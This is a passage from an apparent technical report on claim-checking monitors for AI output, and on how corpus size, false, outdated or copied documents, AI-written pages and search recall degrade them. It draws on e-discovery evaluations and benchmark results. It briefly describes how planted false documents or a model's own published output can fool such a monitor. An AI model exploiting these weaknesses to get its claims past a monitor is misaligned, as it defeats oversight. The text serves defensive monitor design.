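| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87 | 99 | 52 | 51 | 98 | 82 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77 | 100 | 50 | 65 | 99 | 91 |
| Qwen3 32B | 83 | 100 | 30 | 42 | 99 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 99 | 27 | 32 | 94 | 75 |

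Every model did worse with articles that gave a wrong answer than with no articles at all. Filler seems almost harmless, but this result is weak evidence about truly irrelevant documents. Llama answered 42% of the questions from memory and 94% with the filler articles, so most of those articles must still have contained the answer. The mixed column is also less reassuring than it looks, because many of the damaged versions, including those with only a mistyped number, still gave the right answer. Damaged versions made up about 79% of the retrieved text in that column.

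A judge's job is to compare claims with the corpus, so it isn't obvious that it should resist a wrong article. Opus probably resisted by relying on prior knowledge. But such knowledge doesn't guarantee resistance, since Qwen had prior knowledge of more of the answers than Opus did and gave far fewer right answers once the articles were wrong. An operator therefore can't count on a stronger judge to make up for false documents.

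In that experiment the packet often held no correct document. Kim (2025), in *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, put a correct document beside a false one. A small model condensed the documents, and Llama 3.1 8B answered from the summary. On one question set, accuracy was 64% with a single correct document, 59% with an added irrelevant document, and 54% with an added false one, in which a wrong name replaced the answer. On two other sets, the irrelevant document lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points and the false one by 4 to 6. A false document thus lowered accuracy about twice as much as an irrelevant one, at least with these small models.

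### Facts that have changed

Many false passages were true when written. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June 2024 onward and picked out sentences where a fact had changed. A language model turned each change into a question with a current and an outdated answer. The team then gave three models each question with four passages, one of them current. In the first test the other three were distractors, and in the second an outdated passage replaced one distractor. The models could also say that they didn't know, and those responses make up the rest of each 100%.

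| Model | Correct, three distractors | Wrong, three distractors | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 5% | 81% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 5% | 69% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 4% | 54% | 20% |

Wrong answers became three to five times as common, even though the prompt gave the current date and the date of every document and told the model to prefer the latest. Sorting the passages by date had opposite effects on different models. Llama 70B answered 88% correctly with the newest first and 74% with the oldest first, while Qwen answered 41% correctly with the newest first and 62% with the oldest first. Operators who want to sort by date therefore need to test the order on the judge they use.

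A date filter acts earlier, during the search. Ouyang and colleagues lowered the scores of older documents, and the share of questions with an outdated document in the first five results fell from 88% to 50%. The share with a current document also fell, from 87% to 70%. That is a large loss, although their outdated documents were earlier versions of the same articles, which are harder to separate from current ones than most old pages would be.

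The questions in that test all concerned the present, but many claims concern other periods. Checking "Alder's hospital had 200 beds in 2015" may require a document from 2015, which a filter that favors recent pages would rank lower. A publication date can also mislead, since a page posted yesterday may repeat a figure from ten years ago. The monitor needs to compare the period the claim refers to with the period the passage describes, but few documents state the period they describe in a form that a program can read.

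### Copies counted as confirmation

When passages disagree, the simplest rule is to go with the majority. The reasoning behind it comes from the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ.

Each L is a source's likelihood ratio, the probability of its report if the claim is true divided by the probability if it is false. The formula holds only if the sources make their errors independently. If each source doubles the odds that a claim is true, five independent sources multiply them by 2⁵ = 32, which raises a 20% probability to 89%. Five copies of one source only double the odds, which raises the probability to 33%, so anyone who counts them as five sources will be far too confident.

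Between these cases are reports that share a source but also contain work of their own. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for sources with normally distributed errors of equal size. If the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then k sources are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7, so they multiply the odds by roughly 3.2. That is much closer to 2 than to 32, but deleting four of the five would still throw away some evidence.

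Copying is common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) sampled 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample left out most of the full collection. Most copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication.

The team then showed four models one or more invented news reports and asked them whether false claims about invented people were true. The table gives the percentage of false claims that each model accepted.

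| Judge | One report | Three identical reports | Three differently worded reports | Three identical reports and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

The two small models treated reprints almost as if they were separate confirmations. Repetition alone was not enough for Llama, which accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less sensitive to copies, but it accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings, even though rewording a story doesn't add a source.

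The last column tests a simple form of *provenance tracking*, in which the monitor records where each passage came from and passes this to the judge in a note. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently acted on the note, but it rejected every claim, including the true ones. It should have given three copies the same weight as one report, and with one report and no note it had accepted 64% of the false claims. In medicine, *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a related failure, in which models that check claims give too much weight to several papers from the same clinical trial.

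Telling the judge to count each source once can also make its estimates worse. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali gave four models an artificial problem whose correct answer a program could calculate. When reports from the same source had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction exactly, and their estimates moved further from the correct probability. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates worse when the errors were independent and better when the reports were true copies. The prompts stated how strongly the reports depended on each other, which a monitor would rarely know.

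Removing copies before the judge reads them works better. In a simulated news stream where each false story had ten reprints, Metales and colleagues showed the judge only one report from each group of copies. Phi4 then accepted 33% of the false claims instead of 57%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 65% instead of 75%. Across the four judges, acceptance of true claims fell by at most about 4 percentage points.

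A rule that requires two separate groups of reports, with no judge, did much worse. The program that detects copies missed 8% of them, and any missed copy looks like a new source. With ten reprints, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and the rule accepted 57% of the false stories. It also rejected the half of true claims that had only one source.

The usual detector of copied articles looks for shared runs of words, so it misses reworded copies. It found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that three language models had rewritten. A second detector compares names, numbers and quotations, assuming that independent reporting adds new ones. It caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it detected only 17% of the articles that journalists had written themselves from a shared source, so a monitor that uses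 it will still count many dependent reports as independent.

The same problem affects systems that check for agreement across different kinds of source. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, Xie and Ni (2026) check each claim in a news summary against the original article, Wikipedia and the open web, and treat disagreement as a warning. This protects against gaps in any one of the three, but less well against shared errors, since many web pages take their facts from Wikipedia.

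### AI-written text in the search results

Language models make rewording text very easy, and some search programs rank the reworded versions above the originals. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 dense retrievers on 14 collections that paired human passages with AI-written versions of the same meaning. The five retrievers trained mainly on labeled pairs of queries and relevant passages ranked the AI versions higher on every collection, including FEVER and two other fact-checking sets. The other eight did not consistently rank either version higher. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) also describes mixed results for search that matches shared words.

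Retrievers' preference for AI-written text seems to come from their training data. In MS MARCO, the passages labeled relevant are more fluent than the rest, and AI-written text is also more fluent, so a retriever can learn to favor fluency itself. When Huang and colleagues trained three other retrievers on MS MARCO, all three shifted toward AI text. The training recommended for large indexes can therefore introduce this bias. Training with wrong passages that match the right ones in style reduced the bias, as did removing the component associated with it from the finished vectors. The bias was usually small. On the FEVER collection, four of the five retrievers gave AI passages no more than about 52% of the weight in the first five results.

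In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) measured how accumulating AI text affects search results and answers. For each of 1,000 queries, they started with ten web pages and added 20 articles that a small model had written by combining those pages. The AI articles made up 67% of the pool but about 80% of the first ten results. Answer accuracy stayed about the same, at 68% with BM25 as the ranker and 70% with a language model.

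An accuracy test would therefore have shown nothing wrong. But all 20 articles came from the same ten pages, so eight results that seem to agree may all come from one original. An error in that original would then appear several times in different words. Deliberately planted false documents are a separate danger. In the same study, they made up as much as 24% of BM25's top ten results but almost none of the language-model ranker's.

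A monitor is also at risk if it searches text written by the model it checks. Suppose the model invents a birthplace for Acme's founder, and someone publishes the answer. The next time the model makes the claim, the monitor may find that page and accept the claim. In simulations, *RAG Collapse* (2026) found that models' responses collapsed when the models retrieved articles they had written, and it leaves open whether any remedy would work in practice. An operator can at least keep the model's output out of the index.

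### Weighting sources and reporting conflict

A monitor could give more weight to more reliable sources. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of doing this in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, using 611 claims for which Google's first ten results included pages on both sides. For example, the BBC and Iran's Mehr News Agency disagreed about whether the footballer Paul Pogba had left the French national team over remarks by President Macron. The sources' reliability ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets.

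About 80% of the 611 claims were false, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 80% of the time. A majority vote over the passages had almost exactly the same accuracy. The table therefore uses macro-F1 (here out of 100), which gives true and false claims equal weight.

| Use of source ratings | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None, majority vote | 46.0 | 45.8 |
| None, judge reads all passages together | 66.1 | 70.8 |
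| Remove low-rated sources before ranking | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Add a credibility score to the ranking | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Describe the source beside each passage | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Describing the source to the judge helped by about two points, and removing low-rated sources made almost no difference. Adding credibility to the ranking made the results worse. The ranking score was

s = relevance + β × credibility,

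where β sets the weight of credibility. With β = 0.5, a local newspaper's passage with a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.3 scores 1.05. A national newspaper's passage with 0.7 and 0.9 scores 1.15 and ranks higher, even if only the local paper mentions Alder's hospital. A reliable publisher isn't evidence for a claim it never discusses.

Ratings also miss most sources of misleading pages. Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged only 30% of them as unreliable. A rating covers a whole outlet, but a monitor has to check individual statements, and even reliable outlets make mistakes and leave outdated pages online.

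When the monitor can't determine which sources are right, it can report the disagreement. AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that Ge and colleagues drew on, has a separate label for conflicting or selectively chosen evidence. That label is more useful to a reader than "not enough information", because the monitor can show the passages on each side and their dates. The judge also doesn't have to choose between a current page and an outdated one that look equally sound.

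Deciding how much disagreement should count as a conflict is difficult. In Ge and colleagues' data, GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 of 3,180 claims, but people confirmed the conflict for only 287 of them. A rule that reports a conflict whenever any passage disagrees will also trigger more often as packets get longer. If each passage has an independent 3% chance of wrongly contradicting a true claim, eight passages produce a spurious conflict 22% of the time, and forty produce one 70% of the time. Copies make this worse because one mistaken page can look like several independent sources. The monitor should therefore group copies first, then check whether at least one apparently independent source supports each side.

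### What filters remove

Filtering a corpus by source, date or quality looks cheap because most claims have plenty of evidence to spare. If a filter keeps each good document with probability g, independently, the chance that at least one of m good documents survives is

1 − (1 − g)^m.

With g = 0.9, a claim with three good documents keeps at least one 99.9% of the time, but a claim with only one loses it 10% of the time. After three such filters in a row, the single document survives only 73% of the time, while a claim with five documents still almost always keeps at least one. These losses would barely change an average over common claims.

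The independence assumption favors the filter, because documents on rare claims are often the kind that quality rules penalize, such as old scanned records, small local newspapers or tables with little prose. Ge and colleagues also warn that removing unreliable sources can remove counter-evidence, because the judge may recognize a false claim only from a page that repeats it.

Filtering harms a monitor mainly by causing false alarms and abstentions. Removing the only page that supports a false claim rightly stops the monitor from passing it, but removing the only page that supports a true claim makes the monitor flag the claim or abstain. A test that counts only false passes would therefore give an empty corpus the best score, and will make almost any filter look good.

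Grouping copies is the safest of these remedies because one member of each group stays in the packet, but it can fail when a document is outdated. An updated page is usually a near-copy of the old one with a single figure or name changed, so a detector may put both in the same group. Metales and colleagues kept the earliest report in each group, which makes sense for tracing a story to its origin but would discard the updated page here. A monitor should compare the names and numbers in two near-copies before merging them, and keep both copies if those details differ.

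The other remedies do less harm when they are used to label documents than when they are used to filter them out. The monitor can keep every document in the index, label each with its source, date and copy group, and use those labels only when it builds the packet. If several independent documents address a claim, the monitor can drop the older or less reliable ones. If only one does, the monitor can show it to the judge with its date and origin and tell the user that the verdict rests on a single source.

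## Estimating what a search missed: evidence from e-discovery

Labels for source, date and copy group help only with documents that the search returns. When a monitor abstains on the claim that Acme's founder was born in France, the corpus may hold no evidence or the search may have missed it, and the packet can look the same in both cases. An operator can measure precision by reading the passages the monitor retrieved, but measuring recall also requires knowing how many of the unread passages it didn't retrieve are relevant.

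Lawyers have faced the problem of missed documents for decades. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and *e-discovery* is the part of this process that covers emails and other electronic files. *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard, Baron and colleagues, 2010) describes a federal case against tobacco companies in which the government searched 18 million White House emails. The search returned 200,000 messages that might be relevant, and 25 people spent six months reading them. Courts sometimes penalize a party that fails to find important evidence, so lawyers have a strong reason to ask how much their searches miss.

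### Lawyers who thought they had found 75%

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested the search system that lawyers used to defend a company in a large lawsuit. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. The system, IBM's STAIRS, returned every document that contained a given combination of words. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned these into queries. The lawyers read the results and asked for more searches until they stated in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents.

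Blair and Maron calculated results for 40 of the requests. On average, 79% of the documents the lawyers received were relevant, but the searches found only 20% of the relevant documents in the collection. Recall ranged from 3% to 79%.

The lawyers knew these documents unusually well. Blair (1996) adds in *STAIRS Redux* that the same four people had selected every document in the collection over the course of a year. They remembered the gist of what they had read but not the wording, which they needed to search by word. Since most of what they retrieved was useful, they had no reason to suspect that much was missing. The information scientist Don Swanson had named this mistake the "fallacy of abundance" in 1960. A packet of eight relevant passages about Acme can give a monitor's operator the same false confidence.

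One of the requests concerned an accident, and the paralegals searched for that word and some names. Many relevant documents called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty", and the people who might have been to blame were especially likely to use such terms. For another request, the paralegals used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. A search for "trap correction" missed documents that called the same thing "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" or the "air truck". Tracing these names took more than 40 hours, and the evaluators stopped only because they ran out of time. A dense retriever would probably connect "accident" with "incident", but "Roman circle" and "air truck" are not related in ordinary English.

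The size of the collection made this worse. Some single words matched over 10,000 documents, so the searchers combined as many as four or five words to get a list short enough to read. For such a query to find a relevant document, the searcher has to think of each word and the document has to contain it. A five-word query therefore has ten conditions to meet, and if each has an independent 0.7 chance of being met, the query finds 0.7¹⁰ of the relevant documents, or about 3%. Current search programs don't require every word to match, but a monitor's fixed-length pool can also leave out relevant documents.

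### How the evaluators found the missing documents

Nobody could read all 40,000 documents for every request, and a random sample of the whole collection didn't help because relevant documents were so rare. A typical request had only 100 to 200 of them, and Blair reports that a sample drawn as a check contained no relevant documents that the lawyers had missed.

The evaluators therefore sampled where missed documents were likely to be. Suppose a successful query required the terms A, B, C and D. A document with A, B and C but not D didn't match, though it was probably on a similar subject. Four terms give 2⁴ − 2 = 14 groups of documents that contain some of the terms but not all. The groups don't overlap with each other or with the original results, so the evaluators never counted a document twice. They also widened the groups with synonyms. They drew random samples from the groups and gave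 them to the lawyers, who didn't know these documents came from outside their search results.

Relevant documents outside these groups weren't counted, so true recall was probably below 20%. Blair points out that an evaluator who searches less thoroughly for missed documents will find fewer of them and therefore report a higher recall. IBM's own studies had reportedly put the recall of STAIRS at 80% to 90%.

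### What the critics replied

Salton (1986), in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, argued that the STAIRS results were typical, and even good. He compared them with an evaluation of Medlars, a medical search service with over 700,000 documents that human experts had indexed by subject. Narrow Medlars searches had 80% precision and 19% recall, almost the same as STAIRS. Broad searches had 89% recall but only 20% precision, and users had to look through 500 to 600 documents per search. By this argument, the lawyers needed high recall but had searched too narrowly to get it.

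Salton also objected that the STAIRS study never compared full-text search with a manual index, or a large collection with a small one. Both objections are fair, because Blair and Maron concluded that full-text search works poorly in large collections after testing only one system on one collection. Salton cites a NASA test in which a search of 44,000 titles and abstracts had a recall of 78%, so search doesn't necessarily fail in a collection of about that size.

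None of this explains why the lawyers believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents when they had found only 20%. If anything, Salton's argument makes the gap more worrying, because the lawyers could have broadened their searches if they had known they needed to. The comparison with Medlars may also be too optimistic. Salton suggests that irrelevant documents are easy to exclude in a collection that covers all of biomedicine. Every document in the STAIRS collection concerned the same lawsuit, so a broader query would have returned more irrelevant documents that were hard to distinguish from relevant ones.

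### Pooling in large collections

TREC began running a Legal Track in 2006 to test search methods for e-discovery. Its first collection contained 6.9 million documents that tobacco companies had released under a legal settlement. Assessors couldn't judge every document for every request, so the organizers began with *pooling*, the usual method at TREC. Assessors judge only the documents that at least one competing system ranked near the top, and the evaluation treats the rest as irrelevant.

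Pooling works if the systems together find nearly everything. In 2006, the pools came mainly from the first 100 results of six research groups and averaged 800 documents per request. The organizers had written narrow requests, hoping each would have only a few hundred relevant documents. In 2007, they again used narrow requests but allowed up to 25,000 results per submission and had assessors judge a random sample of the much larger pool. Oard and colleagues report that this sample implied an average of about 17,000 relevant documents per request.

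A shallow pool makes recall look far too high. Suppose a request has 17,000 relevant documents, the pool contains 400 of them, and a system returns 300 of those 400. Its apparent recall is 75%, but its real recall is less than 2%. Pooling also penalizes new systems that use different methods to find relevant documents outside the pool, because nobody has judged those documents. Early studies found little such bias in collections of a few hundred thousand documents. According to Oard and colleagues, the first clear case came from a collection of more than a million, where pooling put one class of search systems at a disadvantage. If a corpus grows but the pool depth stays the same, the share of relevant documents that nobody has judged will usually grow too.

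The deeper sample allowed a fairer test of the lawyers' usual method. For each request, two lawyers, one for each side, had negotiated a query. In 2007 these queries found on average 22% of the relevant documents in the pool, close to the STAIRS result. Programs that rank documents did no better that year when they returned the same number. On the broader requests of 2008, seven of the ten teams submitted at least one set of results with higher recall than the lawyers' queries.

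### Sampling what the search left behind

Pooling misses whatever every system misses. The alternative is to draw a random sample from the documents that the search didn't return and count the relevant ones. Suppose a search of a million documents returns 20,000, of which 8,000 are relevant. That leaves 980,000 documents. A person reads a random sample of 2,400 of them and finds 6 that are relevant. Then

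missed documents ≈ 980,000 × 6/2,400 = 2,450, and

recall ≈ 8,000 / (8,000 + 2,450) = 77%.

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the count of 6 relevant documents in the sample. Another sample of the same size might easily have contained 3 or 10. The exact 95% interval for the share of relevant documents runs from about 0.09% to 0.54%, which means between 900 and 5,300 missed documents and a recall between 60% and 90%. If the person read four times as many documents and found 24 relevant ones, the recall estimate would stay at 77% and its interval would narrow to between 69% and 84%.

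The number of relevant documents in the sample matters much more than the number of documents read. If the sample contains x of them, the typical relative error in the estimate of missed documents is about 1/√x, or 41% when x is 6. To expect x relevant documents when a share p of the remainder is relevant, a person has to read

n = x/p

documents. Now suppose the evidence is a hundred times rarer, so the search finds 80 relevant documents and misses about 25. Recall is still 77%, but only one document in 40,000 of the remainder is relevant, and finding 6 would require a sample of 240,000. A sample of 2,400 would contain none 94% of the time. If it did contain none, the person could say with 95% confidence only that the search had missed fewer than about 1,225 documents, which is compatible with a recall anywhere from 6% to 100%. Adding irrelevant documents has the same effect. If they make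 the remainder ten times larger, the same precision requires a sample ten times larger.

Sampling more heavily where missed documents are likely gives a more precise estimate for the same amount of reading. In the first example, suppose the 20,000 documents ranked just below the cutoff contain 2,000 of the missed ones, and the other 960,000 contain 450. If the person reads 1,200 from each part instead of 2,400 from the whole, the standard error of the estimate falls from about 1,000 documents to about 620. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the larger part, where the sample will often contain no relevant documents.

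The Legal Track ran into this limit in 2010. For each request, assessors judged every document that any system ranked in its first 100, but only about one in 1,100 of those that every system ranked below 10,000. Each relevant document found in the lowest-ranked group therefore counted as about 1,100 in the estimate. For one request, *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2010) gives an estimate of 2,544 relevant documents, with a 95% interval from 479 to 4,608.

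### Whether a system can estimate its own recall

Sampling would be unnecessary if a search program could estimate how much it had missed. The 2010 track tested this on eight requests and a collection of 685,592 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. Each team received at least several hundred documents that people had already judged, and had to estimate the probability that each document in the collection was relevant. Adding up these probabilities for a set of documents gives the expected number of relevant ones. Dividing the total for the first 20,000 results by the total for the whole collection gives the system's own estimate of its recall. The table compares some of these estimates with the recall the organizers measured, averaged over the requests.

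| Submission | Recall the system estimated | Recall measured |
|---|---|---|
| Xerox | 52% | 50% |
| Open Text, first submission | 39% | 38% |
| Open Text, second submission | 69% | 44% |
| Democritus University of Thrace | 87% | 30% |
| Backstop and Cleary Gottlieb | 8% | 43% |

Some estimates were very good, but a user could not have identified them from a system's own output. The team from Thrace submitted what seems to have been a single ranking with three sets of probabilities, which gave recall estimates of 43%, 70% and 87%. The measured figures also contain sampling error (one recall, for a single request at a longer cutoff, came out at 100.6%), but this is unlikely to explain differences as large as the last two in the table. A monitor that uses its own scores to decide whether it has searched enough has the same weakness. Its operator can trust the scores only after checking them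 against judgments people made independently of the search.

### When the assessors are wrong

The estimate also depends on how accurately people judge the sample. In a 2008 check, a second assessor agreed with only 58% of the first assessor's "relevant" judgments. Oard and colleagues warn that even a very low error rate can ruin an estimate when relevant documents are rare. An assessor who wrongly accepts one irrelevant document in 500 will make about five such mistakes in a sample of 2,400. In the worked example, five of the six "relevant" documents could be errors, in which case the search missed only about 400 documents and its recall was 95%.

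A second person can reread the six documents in a few minutes, which removes most of this problem. Rereading them doesn't help with the opposite error, in which the first reader overlooks a relevant document among the other 2,394.

Assessors can also disagree about what counts as relevant. In the Legal Track's interactive task, one senior lawyer per request made the final decision. In 2008 the teams appealed 966 of the first assessors' judgments, and the senior lawyers overturned 79% of them. The teams chose which judgments to appeal, so this isn't the overall error rate, but it shows that some apparent search failures are disagreements about what counts as relevant. For a monitor, the equivalent disagreement is about whether a passage settles a claim or only supports part of it. An operator should write down a rule for deciding this before anyone counts missed evidence.

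### Searching again with what the last search found

In the interactive task, recall also varied widely between searches of similar precision. Four teams searched the tobacco collection in 2008 for documents about cigarette marketing in shops. Each could consult the senior lawyer for up to ten hours. All four had a precision between 71% and 81%. The team that consulted the lawyer for eight hours found 62% of the relevant documents, and the other three, which spent much less time doing so, each found under 20%. One request and four teams are too few to show that consultation caused the difference in recall. In 2009, five of 24 submissions reached a recall of 70% or more, and four of those five also had a precision of at least 70%.

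TREC's Total Recall Track tested a more systematic way of learning from feedback in 2015 and 2016. A program presents a document and immediately receives a judgment of whether it is relevant. It trains a classifier on all the judgments so far, reranks the remaining documents, and presents the ones most likely to be relevant. Each relevant document can lead to others that share its vocabulary, much as "trap correction" led the STAIRS evaluators to "wire warp", and nobody has to think of the words in advance.

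*TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2016) reports results for 34 topics in 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida. If a topic had R relevant documents, the organizers' baseline program found on average 68% of them after R judgments, 86% after 2R and 93% after 4R. The program stopped once the number of irrelevant documents it had presented exceeded half the number of relevant ones plus 1,000, and its recall then averaged 94.5%. Two commercial teams, whose staff combined their own searching and reading with software, stopped at about 74%. On six topics in a collection of 2.1 million emails, the baseline reached 95%, so its recall didn't suffer from a collection seven times larger.

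These figures are so high partly because the organizers scored the program against the same official judgments it had received on every document it presented. When three other assessors independently judged a sample of the documents, the baseline's recall was between 70% and 73% by each assessor's judgments and 88% by their majority vote. The lower figures may reflect the assessors' mistakes rather than documents the program missed. If only 70% of the documents that an assessor accepts are really relevant, a perfect search will appear to have a recall of 70%. The true recall probably lies between the single assessors' figures and the official one.

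A monitor can't use this method for every claim, because the stopping rule alone requires over 1,000 judgments. Having a language model write follow-up queries, as in Dong and colleagues' system, applies the same principle with less work. With either method, a wrong judgment does more damage than it would in a single search, because the next round will search for more passages like any distractor the judge accepts as evidence.

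### Language models as document reviewers

A language model can also read every document in a collection in place of a human. The law firm Redgrave tested this in 2026 on 45,004 documents from opioid lawsuits. It compared a language-model tool from the software company Relativity with Relativity's older tool, which learns from human judgments. An expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. The language model had a recall of 88% on these 73 documents, and the older tool had 64%.

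Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalyzed the data and argue that the comparison was unfair. The older process counted a document as found only if junior lawyers also accepted it, and they rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. The language model's selections did not have to pass this check. The table shows recall when both tools follow the same rule.

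| Documents that count as found | Older tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that the junior lawyers also accepted | 64% | 60% |
| All those that the tool selected | 97% | 88% |

The second row makes the older tool look better than it should, because that tool had selected 34,409 documents, or about three quarters of the collection. The language model's published recall and precision imply that it selected only about 22%. Cormack and Grossman also report that a program of their own, trained on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' judgments, did about as well as the language model and ran in seconds. They developed that method, so they have an interest in the result. The test covers one case, and the language model may have benefited from how much has been published about opioid lawsuits. Even so, with a stricter cutoff the language model agreed with the expert more often than the junior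 lawyers did. The language model and the expert both accepted 42% of the documents that either one accepted, compared with 32% for the junior lawyers and the expert.

Reading everything removes the risk that a search will miss evidence, but 45,000 model calls per claim would be far too many for a monitor. It would be more realistic to have the model read only the sample of unretrieved documents. The Redgrave figures imply that the language model wrongly selected about 17% of the irrelevant documents. In a sample of 2,400 with 6 relevant documents, it would therefore flag about 410 irrelevant ones along with 5 of the 6. Counting all of these as missed evidence would make the estimate about 70 times too high, so a person would need to check the flagged documents, which would mean reading about 420 instead of 2,400. The error rate might well be lower in practice, because most unretrieved documents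 have nothing to do with the subject.

Newer models seem to do better on a related task, screening the titles and abstracts of papers. *Beyond Passing Tests*, a 2026 review of research on AI-written code, used Claude Opus 5.5 for this. An engineer who didn't know the model's decisions checked a random sample and included 53 papers, of which the model had excluded 2 (3.8%). With so few papers, the true rate could be as high as 13%. The 3.8% also leaves out any relevant papers that the reviewers' searches didn't find.

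### One evidence set instead of every document

Low recall is a serious failure in e-discovery because the aim is to find every relevant document, as far as that is practical. A monitor needs only one complete evidence set per claim. Suppose m passages in the corpus could each settle the claim alone, and the search finds each of them with probability r, independently of the others. By the same arithmetic as for filtered documents,

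P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − r)^m.

| Recall, r | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 77% | 77% | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A search with the same recall as the STAIRS lawyers' would still find evidence for 89% of claims that had ten separate sources. We therefore can't use the e-discovery figures to predict how often a monitor will fail on well-documented facts. They are much more relevant to claims with only one source, where the chance of finding the evidence is r. For the claim about Acme's founder, which needs three passages, the chance falls to r³, or 46% when r is 77%.

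The formula is too optimistic when passages tend to be found or missed together. Copies match a query equally well, so m should count only separately written sources. Separately written sources can also be missed together when they share a vocabulary that the query lacks. In the STAIRS collection, the people involved in the accident avoided the word "accident", so a search for that word would have missed most of what they wrote, however many memos there were.

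Suppose, for example, that half of all claims use the same terms as their evidence, and the search finds each passage with probability 0.9. The other half use different terms, and the probability is 0.1. Average recall is 50%, so with five passages per claim, the formula predicts that the search will find evidence for 97% of claims. It actually finds evidence for nearly all of the first half and 41% of the second, or 70% overall. With ten passages per claim, the actual figure is only 83%. More documents help least with the claims that the search handles badly, and average recall doesn't show how many of those there are. A second query in different words helps more because it raises r for these claims.

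One evidence set is also not enough when the documents disagree. Suppose ten old pages say that Alder's hospital is open and one recent notice says that it has closed. With an r of 50%, the search finds at least one old page 99.9% of the time but finds the notice only half the time. When it misses the notice, the judge receives only support for the outdated claim, and the result is a false pass. To rule that out, the monitor would need recall as high as the lawyers', at least for evidence against the claim.

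An operator can estimate how common such failures are by sampling claims instead of documents. For example, people could take 200 claims on which the monitor abstained and search the corpus for each as thoroughly as they can, using several differently worded queries. If they find sufficient evidence for 30 of them, the search or a later step lost that evidence in about 15% of abstentions, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 21%. They should also sample claims that the monitor passed and look for evidence against each one. Both results are minimums because the people will miss some evidence too. Blair's warning also applies here, since the monitor will look better if they search less thoroughly.

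## Finding which stage causes the decline

Checking abstentions by hand shows how often a monitor loses evidence, but not whether a larger corpus caused the loss or at which step it happened. To find that out, someone has to run the same claims against a small corpus and a large one, with the same judge and packet size, and save the passages and verdicts at every step. Pavlíček and colleagues did this in November 2026 with the hybrid-search monitor described earlier.

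### The same claims with small and full collections

The test used 293 claims, with 100 from FEVER, 93 from its successor FEVER 2.0, and 100 from AVeriTeC. People wrote the FEVER 2.0 claims to fool fact-checking systems, while the AVeriTeC claims are real ones that professional fact-checkers had investigated. The judge was always Qwen 3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and it always received the packet of up to eight passages described earlier.

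The small stores contain only the evidence that annotators had recorded. A search that returns 40 candidates from about 50 passages can hardly miss anything, so these stores show what goes wrong after the evidence has been found. The full Wikipedia collection has 5.4 million pages, split into two-sentence passages. In AVeriTeC, each claim has its own collection of archived web pages.

| | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
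|---|---|---|---|
| Small store | 46 passages | 52 passages | 1 to 10 notes per claim |
| Full collection | 20.8 million passages | the same 20.8 million | 0.1 to 2 million passages per claim |
| Accuracy, small store | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy, full collection | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| Change in points (95% interval) | −19.0 (−30.3 to −9.8) | −17.2 (−29.7 to −4.4) | −29.0 (−41.0 to −17.0) |

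The dense half of the search compared each claim with every vector in the collection, so the drop here can't be caused by the faster, approximate indexes that many production systems use.

### Which Wikipedia verdicts changed

FEVER and FEVER 2.0 test corpus growth more cleanly because the full collection still contains the annotated sentences. Together they have 128 claims with evidence and 65 that annotators labeled "not enough information".

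| | Small stores | Full Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Complete evidence in the candidate pool (of 128) | 128 | 111 |
| Complete evidence in the packet (of 128) | 127 | 109 |
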